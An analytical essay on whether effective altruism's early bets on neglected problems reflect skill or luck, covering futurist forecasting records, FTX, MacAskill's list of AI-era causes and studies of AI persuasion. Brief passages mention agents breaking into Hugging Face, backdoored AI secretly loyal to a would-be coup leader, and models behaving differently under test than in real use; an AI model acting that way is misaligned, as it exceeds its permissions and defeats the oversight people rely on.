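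The result depends just as much on how often skilled and unskilled communities are right, and nobody has measured either rate. Important problems that almost everyone has missed are presumably rare, so even a skilled community might be right only 30% of the time, compared with 20% for an unskilled one. Three successes in twelve bets would then be neutral, and three in three would favour skill by only about 3 to 1. But if an unskilled community were right just 5% of the time and a skilled one 50%, three in twelve would favour skill by about 3 to 1. A long list of failures therefore doesn't by itself show a lack of skill.

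A sensible rule is to count as a bet any cause that received at least $1 million or several full-time careers. Including all of Sempere's 100 candidates would be silly, because writing a forum post takes almost no effort, and counting only the causes that people now remember would be worse. The rule leaves out geomagnetic storms and the antibiotic for heart attacks, but includes criminal justice.

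Even then, someone has to decide what counts as a success. Criminal justice reform was a success if a bet only had to flag an important problem, since American prisons are a serious one, but a failure if the money had to do as much good as it could have done elsewhere.

### Bets that stand or fall together

The multiplication in the example assumes that the bets are independent, but those on AI risk and digital sentience are not. If AI had stalled in 2015, hardly anyone would now care about either. If the two were certain to succeed or fail together, their successes would provide only as much evidence as one, and three successes in three would favour skill by 2.5², or about 6 to 1, instead of 16 to 1. The actual overlap is only partial, because AI could have become powerful without anyone taking its welfare seriously. The bet on digital sentience should not count as a full success anyway,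 because nobody knows whether the concern is correct.

The protein grants belong to the same cluster. Baker was already a leader in his field, and the risky part of his plan was relying on machine learning, which was still unproven there. Someone who simply expected machine learning to improve quickly could have made all three bets.

Failures are linked too, so a critic who counts the collapse of FTX, the end of the Future Fund and the trouble with pandemic lobbying as separate mistakes exaggerates the case against the community.

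### Other people who tried to see the future

The closest comparison is with the Extropians, whom Matthews mentioned as futurists who got things badly wrong. This online group of the 1990s wanted technology to free people from ageing and other human limits. For *A Double Feature on The Extropians*, Tabarrok (2023) read their archive and was surprised by how much of today's debate about AI and existential risk they had covered in 1996. He also reviewed forecasts that seven of them made in 1995, including when people would be able to live indefinitely and when self-reproducing machines would eat asteroids, neither of which has happened.

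But some of the early worry about AI came from the Extropians themselves, the same circle that hoped to live forever. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky were prominent members. Effective altruists had many strange ideas to choose from, and they put far more money into AI than into defeating death. Open Philanthropy also looked briefly at machines that build things atom by atom, another Extropian favourite, and did not make them a priority in 2015. Choosing well among such ideas takes more skill than having heard of AI risk early, although one good choice could still be luck.

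Broader studies of futurists reach different conclusions about how bad their record is. Karnofsky (2022), in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, wanted to avoid people who are famous because they got something right, so he asked Arb Research, a small consultancy, to grade the non-fiction predictions of three science-fiction writers. Among predictions looking at least 30 years ahead that Arb could score, Isaac Asimov got about 44% right, Arthur C. Clarke about 47% and Robert Heinlein about 32%. On the hardest predictions, Clarke got 58% right and Heinlein got one right out of 17.

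Karnofsky thinks this is a decent record for people who were mostly guessing, and that more careful forecasts about AI deserve at least as much trust. He was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy at the time and had argued that AI could make this the most important century in history, so he had a reason to want this result. But he chose the three writers before he knew how they would score.

Dan Luu, a software engineer, started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found that all of them had done poorly. He rated Ray Kurzweil's predictions 7% accurate, Michio Kaku's 3% and Patrick Dixon's 10%. Several others' predictions were too vague to score. The futurists typically failed by applying one big idea, such as exponential growth, to subjects they barely understood. The accurate predictors he found mostly knew their subject deeply and learned from their mistakes. According to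 *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, a forum post about Luu's work, he considers this evidence against longtermists' attempts to predict the distant future.

Luu's explanation is plausible, but he chose the accurate predictors from memory and may have forgotten the knowledgeable engineers who were wrong. If he is right, effective altruism contains both kinds of predictor, since Karnofsky relied on people who worked in machine learning, while MIRI reasoned from general principles.

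### Who marks the answers

Kurzweil's score varies widely depending on how his predictions are graded. He claims to be right 86% of the time. A 2013 review of his predictions for 2009 found about as many hits as misses, and a later review of his predictions for 2019 found almost three misses for every hit. Luu got his 7% from a list cited in an article that repeated the 86% claim. The reviews covered different sets of predictions, but that cannot explain most of the gap between 86% and 7%.

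A single prediction can be just as hard to grade. In 1949 Heinlein wrote that space travel would come "not fifty years from now, but much sooner". Arb marked this wrong, and a reader of Karnofsky objected. The first person reached space twelve years later, so the objection is reasonable unless Heinlein meant space travel for ordinary people.

Someone who grades a vague prediction after the fact can pick the interpretation that came true. *Futurism's Track Record* reports an impression that futurists are much better at seeing what will be possible than at seeing when it will arrive or how it will change society. If so, their admirers will naturally remember the claims about what was possible.

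### Why a low success rate can be worth it

Counting successes and failures can understate the record of a funder that looks for rare, enormous successes. In 2016 Open Philanthropy said it was willing to support work that was more than 90% likely to fail, provided the expected value was high enough. Suppose a funder makes ten grants of $10 million each. Nine achieve nothing and one does $500 million worth of good. The success rate is only 10%, but the good done is worth five times what the funder spent.

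Coefficient Giving's favourite example is the Rockefeller Foundation's support for agricultural research, which led to the Green Revolution and is often credited with saving about a billion people from starvation. One success on that scale would outweigh a very large number of failures. In a footnote to the 2016 essay, the funder admits that such examples may suffer from survivorship bias, since nobody knows how many similar projects failed, but argues that there were never many philanthropists operating on that scale.

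The argument is correct, but it can show that the bets were worth making without showing that the people who made them had a special gift for spotting neglected problems. It also makes the record very hard to criticise, because any number of failures is acceptable as long as a big enough success might still come. A funder who uses the argument therefore has to estimate how large its successes were and subtract its losses, measured in the same way.

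FTX belongs in that sum. If an eleventh bet, added to the ten above, cost $10 million and did $600 million worth of harm, the success rate, which counts only hits and misses, would fall only from 10% to 9%, but a net gain of $400 million would become a net loss of $210 million.

Effective altruists gave Bankman-Fried staff, early money and credibility, so their record should include some of the roughly $8 billion that FTX's customers lost, even though customers later recovered much of it. It should not include the whole loss, because effective altruists did not steal the money. A 5% share, to pick a number purely for illustration, would be $400 million, two and a half times what the Future Fund granted.

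Bankman-Fried talked like a hits-based funder. Carmichael (2023), in *Questioning the analytical methods of Effective Altruism*, quotes him as saying that the best strategy is probably one that fails, and that a community should almost celebrate people who lose everything. Carmichael also gives the defenders' reply, probably correct, that MacAskill and the charities would have begged him not to gamble with their institutions.

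Coefficient Giving now says it looks for projects whose worst case is acceptable. This is the right safeguard, and an alliance that depended so heavily on one crypto billionaire would have failed that test. FTX was not one of Coefficient Giving's grants, so the funder can reasonably leave it off its own list of misses, but anyone who praises the whole community's record should count it.

AI matters far more to the overall record than any other bet, and nobody yet knows whether it is a gain or a loss. If the early safety work helps to prevent a catastrophe, that will outweigh FTX and every abandoned programme many times over. But the work may mainly have sped up the development of dangerous systems, and better housing and cage-free hens would not make up for that.

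## What the record predicts about the next neglected problems

Effective altruists already have a list of problems they hope to be early to next. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill (2025) wants the movement to make the AGI transition one of its main missions. He rejects both letting the movement fade away now that AI safety has become its own field and returning it to global health and farm animals.

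MacAskill's list keeps the existing causes and adds eleven. One is AI character, meaning how a model should behave, such as when it should refuse a request. Another is AI-enabled coups. Seizing a country has always required the cooperation of soldiers and officials, but AI could do much of their work. Gradual disempowerment means that people lose control of society bit by bit as they hand over jobs and decisions to AI. Space governance concerns who may claim resources beyond Earth, which would matter much more if AI made it cheap to build there. The list also includes AI persuasion, AI welfare and political rights for AI systems. He would like about 15% of effective altruists to work mainly on the newer problems for now, and 30% or more later.

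He thinks these problems suit people who take ethics seriously, judge unpopular ideas on their merits, notice the difference between harm to thousands and harm to millions, and will make personal sacrifices to do what they think is right. Some effective altruists have shown these traits. For example, Daniel Kokotajlo gave up a large part of his family's wealth so he could speak freely. But the community also failed to ask who could overrule Bankman-Fried, even though it prized truth-seeking.

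MacAskill admits that the newer fields have few organisations or training schemes, and says this reminds him of AI takeover and biorisk around 2014. If he is right, newcomers should be wary of the first research plans they find, since MIRI later gave up on the research plan it was pursuing in 2014. Biosecurity was easier for donors, who could fund established experts.

### What his readers objected to

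Wei Dai, a former cryptography researcher, doubts that anyone can solve some of these problems without pausing AI for decades. AI welfare, for example, may depend on understanding consciousness. In a comment on MacAskill's post, he feared that the movement would create a group of people whose jobs and status depended on seeming to have solutions, and that this group would make it harder to agree on a pause. MacAskill replied that short delays matter most. He expects that stretching a period of very rapid AI progress from six months to a year would help more than stretching it from ten years to twenty. Wei Dai answered that if a good future requires solving several problems, partial progress on each may be worth little.

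Other commenters doubted that effective altruists were the right people to work on these problems. Raymond D, who works on gradual disempowerment, would not want to double the number of people in these fields if most newcomers judged everything by its consequences for individuals, because they might overlook how cultures and institutions change. The commenter cb thinks effective altruists overrate speculative philosophy because they enjoy it, and that they could easily push a young field in a bad direction. Benjamin M. pointed out that AI ethicists outside the movement were already working on some of these problems, including AI's effect on democracy.

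RobertM thinks much of the list will not matter because an AI far more capable than people would end up deciding such questions itself. Yarrow thinks the list is premature, and in October 2025 put the chance of AGI within seven years well below 0.1%. That forecast was very confident, and it looks worse after a year in which AI passed Cotra's milestones faster than she expected.

Toby Ord used arithmetic to defend working on several problems at once. Suppose there is a 90% chance that AI takes over and, if it does not, a 90% chance that people waste most of the future's potential anyway. The chance of a very good future is then 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. Removing either danger would raise it to 10%, but halving both to 45% would raise it to 0.55 × 0.55, or about 30%.

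MacAskill also gave an example less favourable to his own side, in which the second danger would destroy only half of the future's value. Removing the risk of takeover would then raise the expected value from 5% to 50% of the maximum, while halving both dangers would raise it to 41%. Halving two dangers is probably still easier than removing one. But the argument depends on people knowing how to halve them, and nobody yet knows how to do that for most of the problems on the list.

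### Where outsiders can be early

The bets on AI risk, engineered pandemics and digital sentience had three things in common. People could argue for them before there was much data, few specialists worked on the exact question, and starting cost little. The table gives a rough judgement of how well five of the newer problems fit this pattern.

| Problem | Argument ahead of the data? | Few specialists? | Cheap to start? |
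|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual disempowerment | Yes | Yes | Yes, though nobody knows what would prevent it |
| AI-enabled coups | Yes | Few who understand both AI and coups | Cheap to study, hard to prevent from outside |
| Space governance | Yes | Some space lawyers, few who think about AI | Yes |
| AI character | Partly, since anyone can test today's models | Yes, mostly inside companies | Cheap to study, hard to influence from outside |
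| Persuasion | No | No, many political scientists study it | No, good experiments need thousands of people |

Gradual disempowerment fits the three conditions best, and persuasion fits them worst. However, a good fit only means that effective altruists could be early to a problem, not that they would be right about it. For example, forum posts about time machines fully meet all three conditions. A problem with few specialists also has few people who can spot a mistake, which makes cb's worry more serious.

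### Persuasion

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a person, and rated it again. AI moved their ratings 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, although the debaters included four world champions and had prepared for about eight hours. In the fourth, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with people who had a neutral chat, those who talked to AI gave about 21p more, and those who talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7p more.

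AI won mainly by supplying more information. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. False claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as true ones. Five to ten months later, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

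Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested conditions closer to ordinary use by giving 3,160 people chatbots for eight weeks. One group's chatbot secretly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up, which moved opinion by 1 percentage point. Another group used a normal chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation, which moved opinion by 21 points.

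Both studies found that AI is very persuasive once people are discussing politics with it. The second suggests that these discussions rarely happen by themselves, since most people use chatbots for other things and can change the subject. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, also thinks the main obstacle is getting people's attention. He cites an estimate that AI can win over a voter for $48–75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. That saving is useful to a campaign but far from catastrophic for democracy. Campaigns tried AI texting before the 2026 midterms, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, but Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, found no evidence of AI persuasion working outside studies.

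A 1-point shift could still matter if one company caused it everywhere. If 50 million voters used a chatbot that secretly favoured one side, 1 point would be 500,000 people. This is only an illustration, because the experiment covered just one policy, but it suggests that whoever controls a model is a bigger worry than campaigns that rent one. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the same danger.

Effective altruists deserve some credit for taking AI persuasion seriously, but others were studying it too. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), which Coefficient Giving funded, found that AI models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. But two months after MacAskill's post, researchers from Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere published a study in *Science* of nearly 77,000 people (Oxford Internet Institute,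 *Oxford researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions*). A study that size must have been under way well before MacAskill called the subject neglected.

Researchers have also found some promising remedies. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, showed that telling a model to give only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracy theories. Co-author Adam Gleave is on a list MacAskill quotes of people close to effective altruism. In an experiment with 1,500 people in Britain, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that a chatbot persuades less when people know it is trying to persuade them. Neither remedy would stop someone who runs their own model, and the *Science* study showed that small, widely available models can learn to persuade as well as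 the largest ones.

### AI character

In his 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill said a few people at a few companies decide how AI behaves towards millions of users. He said Anthropic and OpenAI had teams for this but, the last he had heard, Google DeepMind did not. He worries about how AI will behave in rare situations with enormous stakes, such as a constitutional crisis, and about everyday behaviour whose effects add up, such as telling users all their ideas are brilliant.

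MacAskill wants models to be somewhere between a tool that does whatever its owner wants and an independent agent with goals of its own. He takes seriously the argument that a purely obedient AI might be safer, because it would have no reason to seize power and any sign of scheming would be an obvious warning. But he thinks a model trained on human writing might pick up goals anyway. A model that learns to obey every order might also come to resemble the kind of person who does. He says only evidence can settle the question, which makes it a good subject for outside researchers.

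Companies had started writing codes of conduct before MacAskill's post. Anthropic published principles for Claude in 2023, and OpenAI published the first version of its Model Spec in May 2024. In its 2026 constitution, Anthropic tells Claude not to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. This addresses one of the cases that worry MacAskill most. People with early ties to effective altruism, including Amanda Askell, helped shape the constitution.

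Outsiders can learn from a published code what a company wants from its models, but the models may not follow it. OpenAI had a published code when its agents broke into Hugging Face. Effective altruists seem to have noticed an important question early, and some of them are in a position to answer it because they joined the companies. That also means they are judging their employers' products.

### Concentration of power

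Research on AI-enabled coups began quickly, mostly within the movement. Forethought, where MacAskill works, published the report *AI-Enabled Coups* in April 2025. It describes, for example, how a leader could take control using AI systems secretly loyal to him. MacAskill says that by October the training organisation BlueDot had added the subject to one of its course reading lists. He suggests training AI to obey the law and checking models for backdoors.

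Governments have done much less than researchers. The rule in Anthropic's constitution is one of the most concrete responses so far, but it depends on a company restraining itself. Relying on governments to prevent coups is also awkward, because some of the coups people fear would start inside a government.

When OpenAI's board tried to dismiss Altman in 2023, employees helped defeat the attempt by threatening to leave. Their threat would have mattered much less if AI had been doing most of the work, and a leader whom the staff opposed could have ignored them too. The dispute was nothing like a coup, but it shows on a small scale why the worry is plausible. It doesn't show how likely a coup is, and as with engineered pandemics, the clearest proof of the danger would be a disaster.

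### A movement with money in AI

Working on AI risk in 2014 usually meant low pay and some ridicule. By October 2025, MacAskill estimated that a technical safety researcher at some companies could start on about $1 million a year, including shares. Taking such a job may be valuable, but it is no longer a contrarian bet. Governments and universities also watch AI closely now, so effective altruists' head start on the next problem may be months rather than ten years.

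They may also have far more money. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reports that Anthropic was valued at $1.5 trillion when its shares began trading in November 2026. Its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, which would be worth about $75 billion at that valuation. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, reports that about half of Anthropic's employees take part in donation matching, and that one scheme for early staff added three dollars to every dollar they gave.

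Much of this money may never reach effective altruist causes. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, and one historian told Pollard that few technology executives have managed to give away their fortunes. Anthropic may use its fund to help with AI's effects on jobs, which are not on MacAskill's list. But even a tenth of the founders' pledge, spread over ten years, would be about $1.1 billion a year, roughly what Coefficient Giving gave in 2025.

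The head of the Wild Animal Initiative, a charity that studies the welfare of wild animals, told Pollard that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on one funder. Relying on hundreds of Anthropic donors is safer than relying on Bankman-Fried alone, because they won't all commit crimes or change their minds at once, but they own shares in the same company. The movement's other big donors also have ties to the industry. Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn were early investors in Anthropic, and the OpenAI Foundation's wealth is mostly its stake in OpenAI. If a serious accident led governments to restrict AI, these holdings could lose value, and funding for safety work could shrink when people needed it most.

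Staying independent of donors may be a harder problem for the movement than falling share prices. If Wei Dai is right that the world needs a long pause, the best policy would make many of those donors much poorer. This could influence research without anyone being corrupt, since a young researcher can easily guess that a paper on AI character will upset fewer donors than a campaign to stop training new models. MacAskill favours a pause when AI reaches human level, but one commenter, MichaelDickens, complained that MacAskill's list of priorities left out preparing for it. MacAskill wrote the list before the flotation, so there is no reason to blame Anthropic's money for the omission, but that explanation will be harder to rule out for lists that effective altruists write from now on.

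Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, have moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit so they will not profit personally. Other donors could do the same, but this only partly solves the problem, because a charity that owns the shares still has more to spend when Anthropic does well. Selling the shares early and giving long-term grants to people who disagree with the donors would help more.

### Four predictions for 2030

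Effective altruists have been better at some parts of this work than others, so each part needs its own prediction. The probabilities are rough judgements based on a few past cases. Each prediction is to be tested at the end of 2030.

| Skill | Prediction | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing problems | At least two G20 governments each spend $10 million a year or more on research into AI-enabled coups or gradual disempowerment, under any name | 60% |
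| Ranking them | The newer problem on MacAskill's list that gets the most money from Coefficient Giving in 2027 is not the one that gets the most in 2030 | 60% |
| Choosing allies | A court or regulator finds that a person or company behind at least a tenth of the movement's money seriously misled customers, investors or the public | 30% |
| Finding useful action | At least two of the five largest AI developers adopt a measure that effective altruists designed or mainly funded, and independent researchers show that it clearly reduces one of the newer dangers in real use | 35% |

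The first prediction relies on the movement's record with AI, engineered pandemics and mirror life, all of which it took seriously before most governments did. If it comes true, it will be weaker evidence of foresight than those cases, because governments now pay attention to AI. A fair test must also count the problems the list left out. If mass unemployment is the main AI problem of 2030, effective altruists will have missed it or wrongly assumed others would deal with it.

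The movement's record on ranking problems is weaker, since Berger put geoengineering above AI in 2014. MacAskill says his list is in no particular order, so nobody can later check his ranking. Jakob Lohmar, another commenter, thought the movement should do more to compare the new causes before investing heavily in them. If Coefficient Giving changes its top choice by 2030, that might show it had learned something, but it would also mean that donors in 2027 should not have relied much on its first choice.

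A 30% chance of a serious finding against a major donor or company is high, but effective altruists have had only three large alliances with companies (FTX, OpenAI and Anthropic), and FTX has already led to such a finding. Whether a leading effective altruist organisation warned the public first would be a better test of judgement. The warnings about Bankman-Fried mostly stayed private, and people whose salaries depend on Anthropic's shares will have similar reasons to keep quiet. There is about a 75% chance that more than half of philanthropic money for AI safety in 2030 will come from fortunes made mainly in AI companies.

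Research on persuasion is the most likely to produce something useful, because researchers can test a remedy on a few thousand people within weeks and already have two that work in experiments. They can also test whether a model refuses to help with a simulated coup, though it might behave differently in a real one. Gradual disempowerment is much harder to test, since its effects could take decades to appear and researchers haven't agreed on how to measure them.
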